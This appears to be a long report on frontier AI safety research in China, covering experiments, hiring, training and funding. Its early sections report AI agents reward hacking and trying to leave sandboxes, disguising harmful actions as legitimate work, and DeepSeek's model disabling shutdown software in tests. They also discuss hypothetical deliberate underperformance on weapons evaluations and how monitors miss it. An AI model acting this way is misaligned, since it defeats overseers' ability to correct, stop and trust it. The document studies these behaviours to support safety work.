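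During that training, DeepSeek runs millions of agents at once, each in its own sandbox (a sealed-off environment that limits the damage it can do). The company frequently saw agents attempt reward hacking or crash their environments by accident, so it restricted what each sandbox could reach and now counts a crash as a failed attempt. The passage on this gives no rates, so readers can't tell whether agents attempted reward hacking less often afterwards or only succeeded less often. The difference matters to customers because an agent that has learnt only that an exploit is blocked may try it again when a customer gives it more access.

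Alibaba has measured the inclination more directly. According to Colville, its AI business group published a paper in late September that compared how often Qwen3.8 and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai tried to leave a sandbox to obtain answers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tried most often, and Qwen3.8 also made attempts. The researchers did not measure whether the attempts succeeded. It is encouraging that Alibaba published a test on which its own model misbehaved, although doing so had a commercial advantage because a competitor's model did worse.

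### The commercial overlap and its limits

A model that learnt in training to look for a finished answer to copy will be worse at fixing a customer's new bug, because no such answer exists. This gives Qwen's staff a reason to fix the problem even if they don't believe that AI might escape human control.

Companies also build expensive systems for the same reason. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a "multi-layer defense against reward hacking" as part of keeping large-scale training stable. The company spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, of which 12.7 per cent, or roughly $330,000, went on grading the model's attempts. Most of that grading was aimed at better and shorter solutions, so it should not be counted as safety spending. But researchers who can build a system to judge thousands of long attempts have already learnt much of what they would need to supervise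 an agent for safety. Xiaomi has also released training tasks and software, which university groups could use to study how reward hacking develops.

The researchers doing this kind of work were improving coding agents before and still are, so it has not redirected them towards safety. But it gives them relevant skills and first-hand experience of a model doing something they did not intend. Someone who has spent six months watching agents cheat would probably be easier to persuade to study deception than someone who has spent that time making chips run faster.

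Commercial and safety interests stop overlapping when misbehaviour does not harm the company. For example, a model could repair every bug correctly but deliberately do badly on tests of whether it can help with weapons. Customers would be satisfied, the model would pass its safety checks, and the company might even be able to release it sooner. The Qwen monitor would not catch this, because its patterns concern how an agent obtains answers to programming tasks. A team that judged its success by programming scores would have no reason to check for this behaviour.

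Some misbehaviour is even profitable, because a chatbot that flatters users may keep them talking for longer, and an agent that ignores a restriction may finish the job faster than one that stops to ask. Research into these problems needs a motive other than improving the product, or at least managers who plan beyond the next release.

### Agents that put the task first

Universities and outside testers have done more research on AI behaviour that a developer could ignore and still profit. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of Concordia's newsletter, summarises a dozen recent Chinese papers, including several about agents that cause harm while trying to help.

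Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the telecoms company China Mobile placed agents in dilemmas where the only way to complete a task was to do something harmful. Eight of the ten leading models they tested misbehaved more than 65 per cent of the time. Agents were especially likely to misbehave when they saw a sign that someone might shut them down, or when they were loyal to a particular person or group, whose interests they put above everyone else's safety. Stronger reasoning did not reduce the misbehaviour, but shifted it from strategic deception towards breaking rules openly and justifying it.

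The 65 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers had removed every harmless way of finishing the task. An agent in an office can usually ask for help or report that it is stuck. The study is more useful for identifying what triggers misbehaviour.

A Fudan team around Yang Min, a dean of computer science, worked on building such tests with less effort. Researchers can write a test environment by hand, which is reliable but slow, or have a language model simulate it, which is quick but prone to contradictions. For example, a model simulating a bank may report the wrong balance after an agent transfers 5,000 yuan. The Fudan system, AutoControl Arena, runs the files, databases and tools as real code and uses a language model only for conversation and other flexible parts. This keeps the balance correct and still lets researchers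 produce many different scenarios. Realism is still a problem, because a capable agent may notice that the people it is writing to are invented.

With this system the Fudan team found that weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised their actions as legitimate work. This seems to conflict with the Beijing result, in which better reasoning led to more open rule-breaking. Both could be true if reasoning ability and general strength have different effects, or if the Beijing dilemmas gave agents little to gain from concealment. Running those dilemmas inside the Fudan system would help resolve the conflict, which matters because open rule-breaking is far easier for a monitor to catch than disguised rule-breaking.

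Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran the most prominent outside test of a Chinese model in 2026. In October it put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 through 34 evaluations of whether an agent running on the model would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. According to the Reuters report *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, published in The Straits Times, the model behaved better than earlier DeepSeek V4 versions in several tests, including ones about blackmail and dangerous tools. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. That figure fell to 2 per cent when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

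The difference between those two figures is probably the most useful result. Fangcun's researchers attribute the resistance to the model's "drive to finish the job", while the Beijing university team attributes it to self-preservation. A model trying to preserve itself would have much the same reason to resist in both conditions, so the drop to 2 per cent fits Fangcun's explanation better. It also means that an operator can prevent most of the resistance with a sentence of instructions. However, many operators will not think to write that sentence, and 2 per cent is still a lot for a model that Fangcun reported was the most used on OpenRouter in the week after its release.

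Fangcun has a commercial interest in the subject. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told Global Times, a state newspaper, that as more developers enter the field there is a "greater" need for outside testers to act as intermediaries. This interest could bias the company in either direction, since worrying results could increase demand for testing, but harsh reports might put off developers, who are also possible customers. Li took care to say that the evaluation had not identified problems specific to DeepSeek. Fangcun says it received no money, free compute or special access from DeepSeek and used the same public interface as any paying developer.

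The larger problem with Fangcun's results is that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests that includes controlling robots, supports this. In 255 of 660 runs with hazardous tasks (39 per cent), V4.1 Flash's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test. The share varied from 9 to 61 per cent between groups of 110 runs, so a better-designed test might avoid much of the suspicion. It is hard to know whether this made the model look safer or less safe in Fangcun's results. V4.1 Flash may have behaved better than usual, like other models that recognise tests, but it may also have disabled the shutdown software because it believed that nothing in the test was real.

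### Strengths, gaps and where the best work comes from

Chinese researchers can test models for dangerous abilities, build realistic environments for agents and change training to reduce a measured kind of misbehaviour. They have also begun to build protection for agents already in use. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's AgentDoG monitors an agent's actions, raises an alarm and explains what went wrong. The laboratory reports that AgentDoG is better at this diagnosis than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, although an independent repeat of the comparison would be useful. A Tianjin University group has built a system that detects an incident, guides the agent through repairing the damage and writes a rule to prevent it from happening again. The group reports that each step works more than 90 per cent of the time.

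Chinese groups have shown much less about why a model misbehaves and whether its good behaviour is genuine. One way to study the second question is to train a hidden goal into a strong model and test whether researchers who do not know the goal can find it, which requires access to such a model and enough compute to retrain it. Interpretability might help with both questions. Concordia's list includes papers from Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory that look for the mechanisms behind safe or unsafe behaviour. It also includes work from the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. These papers show that Chinese researchers work in both fields, but not that anyone has applied the methods to a leading developer's best model with the developer's help.

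Several titles on the list concern how further training can weaken a model's safeguards. China has an unusually strong reason to study this because so many of its best models are open-weight. Biological risk seems to receive too little attention for its importance. The Shanghai laboratory's first report found that the best models outperformed experts, but the update that followed left the topic out.

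The best single experiment comes from a developer. Only a company like Alibaba can easily train the same model twice, with and without a monitor, and measure the difference over thousands of attempts. Outsiders usually get access to a model only after training, so Fangcun could measure how often DeepSeek's model disabled the shutdown software but could not find out which part of the training caused this. However, researchers outside the developers, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, universities and Fangcun, ask most of the questions closest to frontier safety.

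Some people already work across this divide. Three of the 12 papers in Concordia's newsletter have a named company partner: China Mobile, Tencent and ByteDance. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) sets out an approach to managing the risks of open-weight models, and three of its eight contributors work at Z.ai. Writing a framework is easier than running an experiment, but it puts safety specialists in regular contact with a developer's staff.

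Resistance to shutdown would be a good subject for a joint experiment. A developer could train one version of a coding agent as usual and another with a penalty for interfering with shutdown, much as the Qwen team penalised shortcuts. Fangcun or a university group could then test both versions without knowing which was which, using scenarios the developer had never seen. Outside testing would remove the main weakness of the Qwen study, which used the same monitor for training and scoring, and the developer would provide the access that Fangcun lacked. The experiment would need a few researchers, a modest share of one company's chips and techniques that Chinese groups have already used.

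## Which researchers could move to safety work

Most of the people who could run such an experiment already have other jobs or are about to leave university for one. Some could switch to frontier safety after a few months of reading, while others would need a year or more of training and a patient supervisor. They would also give up different things, such as a part in building a flagship model or a career in the United States.

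### What developers advertise for

Job advertisements are one of the few public signs of whom Chinese developers want to hire. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, written for Epoch AI, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) analysed a June snapshot of the careers sites of DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. They compared the experience required for technical jobs there with that required at four American developers.

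The Chinese postings asked for 1.6 years of experience on average and the American ones for 5.5. Where a posting gave a range, the researchers used the lower end. They counted campus recruitment, which made up nearly 20 per cent of the open engineering roles at the Chinese companies, as requiring no experience. Counting only postings that state a number raises the Chinese average to 3.4 years, so nearly half of the gap depends on how the researchers treated the other postings. The jobs are concentrated in a few cities. Beijing appeared in 63 per cent of postings, and 93 per cent of those with a stated location listed Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai.

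The study does not show how many safety jobs exist. Its published table of work areas has rows for coding, companion chatbots, robotics, science, cars, image and video generation, speech and hardware, but none for safety. The table also records only whether a company had any postings in an area, not how many.

ByteDance has since advertised jobs in frontier safety. In October its AI research division, Seed, set up the Alignment and Preparedness department. ByteDance wants its researchers to train agents that deceive less, hack their rewards less and stop when they lack authorisation. They will also test whether models help with weapons and cyberattacks, build monitors, and measure how easily a model can evade them. OpenAI's posting *Researcher, Misalignment Research* is for a team that looks further ahead, studying risks long before they can cause harm.

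ByteDance is looking for ten AI safety researchers, mainly in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. In its recruitment post, quoted in IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*, ByteDance's Seed team calls the ten an initial group and promises long-term investment. By comparison, Seed planned in April to recruit about 100 students graduating in 2027, according to Huanqiu's *字节Seed启动大模型校招,全球招募100位2027届AI人才* (2026).

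Safety jobs at other developers are harder to identify. UDN's *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控*, citing the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, reports that Chinese model teams have mostly left safety to their companies' general compliance departments, and that Seed is the first frontier laboratory in China to set up a separate safety department. Researchers looking for safety work may therefore have to search compliance jobs. 80,000 Hours notes that DeepSeek has advertised compliance jobs under titles such as "AGI Legal Counsel".

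A job title can also suggest more safety work than the job involves. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists a post for an AI Security Researcher at MiniMax under AI safety and policy. The board's AI-written summary begins with strengthening the model's cybersecurity capabilities, so the researcher might spend most of their time making MiniMax's model better at finding vulnerabilities.

### New graduates and doctoral students

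New graduates from the best Chinese universities can already contribute to leading models. Huanqiu reports that one recruit less than a year out of university helped design the pre-training of ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0, and that an intern who had not yet graduated used reinforcement learning to improve Seed 2.0. In *Eight Days in China*, White writes that the AI researchers he met there in April 2026 were around 25 on average. One laboratory told him it had high-school students on its team.

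A graduate who can train a model still has to learn how to investigate one that may be deceptive. This involves working out how a particular harm could happen, building a test in which it might occur, and ruling out mundane explanations for the result. A good graduate could probably learn the basics in six months working with someone experienced, but would take much longer alone.

Graduates would give up less than any other group by moving to safety work, since they have no field to leave. They would still miss the chance to work on a flagship model early in their careers, which future employers recognise at once. Colville, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, cites a report by the Chinese news outlet LatePost that engineering candidates now struggle to get interviews because AI laboratories have moved from building whole teams to filling particular gaps. A graduate with few offers might therefore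 welcome a safety post. However, a company that hires this way will advertise one only if it sees safety as a gap it needs to fill.

Doctoral students have more practice at choosing a question and finding out why an experiment failed. Those who study agents, interpretability or the robustness of models may only need to apply their methods to safety problems. For example, a student who has spent two years making image classifiers hard to fool knows how to search for inputs that break a system. To test agents, however, that student would need new tools and far more compute than many university groups have.

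New doctoral students are the easiest to recruit because they may lose only a few months by changing topic, whereas a fourth-year student could have to abandon half a thesis. But a student who starts in 2027 may not finish until about 2031, several generations of models later. A final-year student who adds one chapter on agents that evade monitoring could be useful much sooner.

### Content-safety and cybersecurity engineers

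Content-safety engineers know how to bypass a model's refusals and how to fix a weakness without making the model refuse everything. They also know their company's models and the people who approve releases. Much of this knowledge carries over to testing whether a model will help someone build a weapon, if a biologist or chemist helps judge the answers.

Content-safety engineers would need more retraining to test agents. They usually judge a single answer, while an agent test may run for hours and leave a long record of actions. An engineer used to trying a question a few times could also easily declare an agent safe when it fails only rarely. If an agent disables its monitor in 2 per cent of runs, there is a 55 per cent chance that 30 runs will include no such failure, and it takes about 150 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

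These engineers would also give up some job security, because the law requires their present work but not research on deception. ByteDance has reduced that risk by moving people as a group. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, all of Seed's Responsible AI team and some of its Chat team are joining the company's new AI safety and alignment department. The Chat staff are the clearer case of redirection, because they previously worked on chat models, whereas the Responsible AI team had already published safety research. The newspaper does not report how many Chat staff are moving.

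Cybersecurity engineers are closer to agent safety in some ways. They can find holes in a sandbox, recognise an attack in a log and judge whether a model's attempt would have worked on a real system. They also know how to block an exploit, but they would have to learn how training shapes a model's behaviour and how to find out whether the model will look for another exploit.

Developers also want these skills to build more capable models. The Strategist's *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) describes a DeepSeek job for engineers who can write exploit code, design tests and train agents to find vulnerabilities. The same tests could measure a dangerous ability or train a model to have it. A cybersecurity engineer who chose safety research would therefore turn down work that developers are expanding.

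Some developers now have a use for engineers who understand both attacks and safeguards. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models. This is difficult to do well. Colville reports that Moonshot removed dangerous cyber data from a model's training, but the model still scored within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark. Cybersecurity engineers could investigate the source of the remaining ability, perhaps ordinary programming data, and whether an attacker could use it.

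### Reinforcement-learning researchers

Researchers who train agents with reinforcement learning are probably the best candidates at AI developers. They build environments, design rewards and read records of agents behaving in unintended ways. ByteDance seems to agree, since it lists hands-on experience of training agents among several acceptable backgrounds for its safety jobs, while experience in safety fields such as oversight and interpretability is helpful but not required. The posting sets no minimum years of experience.

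Many of these researchers already deal with safety problems at work. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes a developer who trained a company's agents and whose main difficulty was stopping them from hacking websites. The team had written its own safety framework, drawing on work by METR, an American organisation that tests what AI agents can do. Other technicians had spent months working on controlling agents before the internet regulator issued its opinions on the subject.

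Researchers who train agents would mainly need to change how they treat a good result. They usually move on when the score rises, but in safety work they would have to check whether the agent had found a shortcut or recognised that it was being tested. They would also need to keep some tests out of training, so that the agent cannot learn to pass them, and to study misbehaviour that does not hurt the product.

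These researchers would give up a lot by moving to safety work. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek's Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) counted 17 new postings in March, including several for people who build, train or evaluate agents, so they have plenty of other work to choose from. White found that the engineers he met cared a great deal about their models' rankings on public leaderboards, and safety work can lower a model's scores, as the Qwen team's monitor did. Some would not want to move anyway. Technicians at Moonshot told Lingua Sinica's writer that AI safety research was "overrated".

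Researchers do not always have to move to safety work full-time as a group. A team of ten that trains coding agents could give two members the ongoing job of looking for deception and resistance to shutdown, using the same environments and chips. They would keep working with the newest model and could return to capability work later without having fallen behind. A manager might reassign them to capability work before every launch, so the company would have to protect their time.

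### Chinese researchers abroad

Chinese researchers at American and British laboratories could bring back experience that is scarce in China. Someone who has spent several years on a safety team has seen which experiments fail, and has learned how to write up an ambiguous result and how to argue for delaying a release. They would need little technical training to do the same work in China, but would have to learn how a Chinese company makes decisions and what its regulators expect.

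More Chinese researchers with foreign degrees are returning to China. White reports that Chinese graduates of Berkeley, Stanford and similar universities no longer go to American AI laboratories by default, and that most of the Chinese laboratories he visited mix returnees with people trained at home. Returnees tend to follow foreign research more closely, which should help in safety research, where much of the literature is in English. But White describes AI researchers in general, and safety specialists may return less often.

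Some returnees already have enough authority to help a safety team. Wu Yonghui was a vice-president at Google DeepMind before he joined ByteDance, according to TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025). He now heads Seed, and the Alignment and Preparedness department reports directly to him. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, previously worked at OpenAI. Ding and Anderson quote him as saying that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, will reach the point where they can do real harm. Neither runs a safety team, but a research head who is sympathetic to safety work can protect such a team when a launch is late.

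Researchers who return may lose colleagues and earn less. 80,000 Hours warns that working at a company under American trade restrictions, such as Z.ai or Huawei, could later make it harder to get a US security clearance or work with American partners. Travel limits may also make old collaborations hard to keep up.

Researchers can join a Chinese developer without leaving the United States. The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance hiring for AI team in US* reported nearly 100 open US posts at Seed early in 2026, and some of the new safety posts are in San Jose. A safety researcher there could improve ByteDance's models, but would do less to build the field in China, where students and junior colleagues need someone to learn from in person.

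### Young staff and senior supervisors

The low experience requirements make a shift to safety easier in one respect. A 24-year-old has no reputation in another field to protect, and Chinese developers are used to training people on the job. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has said that the company hires for ability rather than experience. A developer that can teach a new graduate to work on pre-training within a year can presumably also teach one to test models for deception.

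Newcomers need someone to teach them, however. A beginner on a pre-training team works beside people who have trained several models, and often learns within days whether an idea has worked. Results in frontier safety are harder to interpret. Suppose a junior researcher finds that an agent switched off its monitor in 12 of 200 runs. The agent may have been avoiding oversight or misread its instructions, or a fault in the test may have made the monitor look like a crashed program. In an afternoon, an experienced supervisor could suggest an experiment to distinguish these explanations, while a team of beginners might take a month or publish the wrong explanation.

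The shortage of supervisors is probably the more serious limit. Developers can recruit able graduates every year, but they cannot hire researchers with eight years of frontier-safety experience in China, where the field barely existed eight years ago. ByteDance's recruitment reflects this difference, as ByteDance Seed is inviting ten "top researchers worldwide" to join the safety team in addition to running its campus campaign.

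Some eminent people in China take severe AI risks seriously. The China AI Safety and Development Association includes Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the government adviser Xue Lan. They can give the field credibility and speak to officials. But *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test frontier models itself. Its leaders are also unlikely to have time to supervise new graduates in hands-on work, such as reading an AI agent's logs.

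Reinforcement-learning researchers with three to six years' experience are probably the most practical source of supervisors, helped by a few returnees. They would be learning the field while supervising others, so early projects should build on methods that other groups have already tried. Professors can also help because, as 80,000 Hours points out, senior academics can start a safety project at any well-resourced laboratory, while younger researchers need one that already does safety work.

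### How large a team DeepSeek could have

Even a serious commitment to safety research would involve few people at a company as small as DeepSeek. The Strategist reports that DeepSeek had fewer than 200 employees in February 2025 and has added only about 100 since. Global Times' *DeepSeek hires 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, application* also gives a total of just over 300. DeepSeek's actual share of staff working on frontier safety is unknown, but if it were 5 per cent, the team would have about 15 members, or about 30 if the company doubled in size.

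Fifteen people could cover perhaps three subjects, with one senior researcher and four juniors on each. DeepSeek would need three supervisors, or six if the team doubled. Five per cent of staff would be at least 40 people at Z.ai, which had more than 800 staff in mid-2025, and about 125 at Anthropic, with around 2,500.

DeepSeek could fill such a team with new recruits, but only if it kept enough posts for safety. If it has no frontier-safety staff now, it would have to assign 30 of its next 300 recruits, or one in ten, to the team. Global Times reports that DeepSeek's second hiring round, which followed one in June, offered about 150 posts, all in engineering rather than AI research. If those 150 count towards the 300, DeepSeek would have to assign one in five of the remaining recruits to safety. The new posts are also for people with two to ten years' experience, so DeepSeek is no longer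 looking mainly for beginners.

### Training routes and where they lead

University groups offer the most thorough training. A student in Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, or in a group at Tsinghua, Fudan or Shanghai Jiao Tong, can spend several years on safety with a supervisor who publishes in the field. 80,000 Hours also lists Fu Jie's project at the Shanghai AI Laboratory on formally verifiable AI, which aims to build systems whose behaviour people can check by mathematical proof. University groups grow slowly, since a professor who takes two doctoral students a year will admit only ten in five years.

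Internships are quicker and give students access to a company's models. Internexxus' *PhD Intern, Responsible AI* (2026) advertises a ByteDance internship for doctoral students, with places in China, Singapore and the United States. Outscal's *Model Safety Policy Project Intern (Seed-Global Data)* describes another for bachelor's and master's students, including those studying law or journalism, who help design safety evaluations. The doctoral internship is closer to research training, while the other could prepare students for jobs in testing or policy.

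Fellowships suit policy researchers better than people who want to run experiments. 80,000 Hours suggests programmes at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Britain, and scholarships at Peking University's Yenching Academy or Tsinghua's Schwarzman College. The two Chinese colleges mainly offer broader knowledge of China and useful contacts. For technical researchers, 80,000 Hours recommends attending a strong graduate school, publishing at leading conferences and working at a major AI company, in any country. Chinese students need security vetting before doing postgraduate work on AI in Britain.

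Courses and reading can help people who already have a job. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, an introduction to the problem of controlling AI, is available in Chinese, and the University of California, Berkeley, publishes a reading list on safety. An engineer who already trains agents could learn a lot this way, as did the team that borrowed from METR's public work. A reading course is less useful to someone who has never run a large experiment, unless it leads to a supervised project.

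There is very little evidence of where people go after such training. 80,000 Hours describes the routes but gives no figures on what people did next. ByteDance has publicised some results from its campus recruits, including members of Top Seed, its programme for outstanding young researchers. Huanqiu's *字节启动2026届Top Seed校招 计划招募约30位大模型顶尖人才* mentions a test of code repair in several programming languages, an agent that operates graphical interfaces and a faster model architecture. None of these is safety research, although a company advertising a recruitment scheme chooses examples to attract applicants.

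Training groups could fill this gap by recording what each former student works on two years after leaving. Suppose a university group trains 20 people in safety, and 12 of them join developers, where two study deception and ten build coding agents. The group would have supplied five times as many people to capability work as to frontier safety at those companies. Some of the ten might still notice dangerous behaviour that their colleagues miss, or return to safety work when a post opens. But if this happened every year, training more students would do less for safety than creating safety posts for those already trained.

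## Who could pay for safety research in China

Safety researchers need an employer who will keep paying them, and most also need chips. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* (5 October 2026) argues that a lack of money holds the field back in China more than ideology does, and concludes that independent safety work has "basically no money". Its author met ambitious people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time, but those around them expected them to get a "real" job eventually. China as a whole has plenty of money for AI, so funding for safety research depends largely on who controls that money and what they want in return.

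### Central science funds

The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, planned to fund nearly 70,000 projects in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026). That total does not show how many projects concern AI safety. A professor does not need a dedicated programme to study safety and can, for example, apply for an ordinary grant on the robustness of agents.

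Such grants suit small projects. A typical grant for a young researcher has been 300,000 yuan over three years, or 100,000 yuan a year. Renting a single high-end AI chip all year, at an assumed 15 yuan an hour, would cost more than that and leave nothing for students. A researcher with this grant can study a small model or write a set of tests. Training a large model twice, with and without a monitor, as Alibaba's Qwen team did, would cost far too much.

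Public money must still be paying for a fair amount of safety research. Concordia AI counted 57 frontier-safety papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, and 20 of the 28 key research groups it identified were at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). At April's pace, Chinese groups would publish about 680 papers in a year. If each paper takes one person six months, and a student or junior researcher costs 300,000 yuan a year, including a little compute, the year's papers would cost roughly 100 million yuan, or about $15 million at seven yuan to the dollar. Both inputs are guesses, so the total could easily be three times too high or too low. Developers pay for some of the papers, but most of the money probably comes from general grants, stipends and salaries that nobody labels as safety funding.

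The state is also starting larger programmes. Global Times' *China steps up frontier science push with new program* reports that the Ministry of Science and Technology named AI among its research priorities for 2026 to 2030, on the same day that the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched a programme of ten projects. The academy will try setting fewer targets in advance, putting less emphasis on papers and allowing more room for failure. Those conditions would suit safety research, where a team may spend a year finding out that its test does not work. However, the ten projects range from dark matter to synthetic cells, and the academy's priority areas for the next batch do not include AI. The ministry's priority is AI in general, so a call for proposals on deception or loss of control would be a much clearer sign that the state wants to pay for frontier safety.

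### City governments and state-backed institutes

The Beijing and Shanghai city governments pay for safety research mainly by supporting institutes. This money can cover permanent staff and shared chips, which a small grant cannot. But it funds the whole institute, so safety research has to share it with the institute's other work. ChinaTalk notes, for example, that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also trains models such as Emu3.5.

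The Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to specialising in safety. It has a dedicated safety programme, released a safety platform called Shu'an in 2026, and co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers in Concordia's database. If each paper takes six months' work, that share would require about 34 people working full-time, less the work done by outside co-authors. But the laboratory also builds the InternLM models, so even there a director can move chips from safety to model training.

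Institute money tends to go to people with credentials and to subjects that officials already recognise, such as model evaluations, risk frameworks and technical standards. ChinaTalk contrasts this with the West, where a young researcher can join a small non-profit and spend years on an idea that neither the government nor a leading developer considers important. Some ideas about AI risk that now seem mainstream began that way. The essay's example of influential state work is the AI safety group of TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, but the group has few positions. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai laboratory.

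A new safety body does not always bring new money. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a coalition of existing institutions, and its people already had jobs at places like Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues point out that this structure meant the government did not have to "pick winners". The government also did not have to fund a new testing institute.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report written largely by Chinese institutes, compares how well 24 countries, including China, are prepared for frontier AI risks. It places each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. The indicator for safety research capacity is based on six yes-or-no facts, including whether the government has dedicated funding for AI safety research. Eleven countries reached the top two tiers on this indicator.

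These tiers are a poor guide to funding. A country needs dedicated funding to reach the top tier, but it can reach the second without any if it has a national safety research body, a published national report and an official method for assessing risk. China had the report and the method when the assessment closed on 31 August 2026, so it could have reached the second tier without dedicated funding if the assessors accepted one of its institutes as a national safety research body. Neither the funding question nor a separate one about budgets for AI governance measures amounts, so a programme of one million yuan counts the same as one of a billion. The report gives neither overall country scores nor the evidence behind each country's tiers, so readers cannot use it to work out how much China spends.

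### The developers

Developers can run the most expensive experiments because they already have the chips and the unreleased models. ByteDance has made the most public commitment. Its Seed team promised its Alignment and Preparedness department computing capacity and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, according to The News International. Seed did not attach a budget, and "comparable" could mean the same number of chips per person, which would give a safety team of ten a tenth as many chips as a model team of 100. Seed also plans to work with universities and other institutions on independent validation of its safety work, which could bring some of them money or access to its models.

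TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) reports that ByteDance set up a separate department in August. The department grew out of a data team established in 2023, and it reportedly finds, generates and cleans training data and checks its quality. Anyone who counted its budget as safety spending would mostly be counting money spent on making better models.

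DeepSeek also has the money for a safety team. In June 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, led a funding round of 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), according to *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. Major institutional investors, including the Chinese government, provided 30 billion yuan of this, and Liang kept full voting control. He could therefore set up a safety team, or refuse to, without shareholders' approval, although the Chinese state presumably has ways of influencing him besides its shares.

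Developers will most readily pay for research that also improves their products, so an in-house safety team would need a budget that the managers responsible for the next launch could not cut.

### Customers of safety companies

Some Chinese companies sell safety as a service. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, more than 6,000 companies have completed the filing required for a public launch. Online vendors offer to guide companies through the filing, and more formal testing firms try to build a full business on safety.

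This market could be larger than the academic one. If each of the 6,000 companies spent 50,000 yuan (an invented figure) on outside help, vendors would earn 300 million yuan, about three times the rough cost of a year's safety papers. But a company that wants approval will mainly buy test questions, filters and paperwork for content safety. It has no reason to pay for a study of deception if the regulator did not request one.

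Frontier safety tests have fewer obvious buyers. When Fangcun AI tested whether DeepSeek's model would resist shutdown, DeepSeek did not pay for the tests, so Fangcun probably treated them partly as advertising. Demand may grow as companies give agents more responsibility. For example, a bank that plans to let an agent move money might pay to learn whether the agent obeys an order to stop. The bank would be much less willing to pay for research into why models resist shutdown, because its competitors would benefit from the findings without paying for them.

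### Chinese donors

In the West, donors pay for much of the research that has no customer. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropy spends between $250 million and $600 million a year on AI safety, and predicts that this will rise to well over $1 billion by 2027 if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. China has potential donors too. Forbes counts 539 Chinese billionaires, worth $2.2 trillion together, and one or two of them could fund a sizeable research field.

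Charitable organisations in China, however, received only about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77 per cent of the Chinese total, while individuals gave 67 per cent of the American total. A Chinese donor to AI safety might therefore be a technology company with commercial interests as an AI developer.

The law also encourages donors to be cautious. Under the Charity Law of 2016, charities must register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. A 2023 amendment added that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party, according to EconoTimes. Most donations go to causes that officials already approve of. Health received 37 per cent of donations in 2023 and education 25 per cent, and 70 per cent of the largest philanthropists gave to education.

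Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, or nearly 10 per cent, although the figures do not list AI safety separately. A donor could probably support safety research with little political risk by paying for a laboratory at Tsinghua or Peking University, since this would count as a gift to education or science. The laboratory would still have to follow the university's rules on research and publication, but it could hire people for several years without promising a product.

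### Foreign foundations

Foreign foundations have money and an interest in frontier safety, but China's 2016 law on overseas non-governmental organisations limits how they can spend it there. A foundation can register a representative office in China or file a temporary activity through a Chinese partner. Unless it does one of these, it cannot run or finance activities in China, according to EconoTimes. If it uses a partner, the money must go through the partner's bank account, and the partner must account for it separately. The police oversee the system.

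The law also affects what kind of research a foundation can support. A temporary activity can last no more than a year before the partner has to file again, which is awkward for a doctoral student who needs four years of funding. Foreign organisations may not fund profit-making or political activities, so a grant to a company like Fangcun would be difficult, and one for policy advocacy could be dangerous for the recipient. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities or scientific institutes come under separate rules, so a joint project between two universities may be the easiest legal way to pay for technical research.

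The law changed where Chinese non-profits get their money. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI cited by ChinaTalk, found that many went from raising 80 to 90 per cent of it abroad to raising 80 to 90 per cent at home. The essay's author doubts that Beijing would allow large-scale foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for safety.

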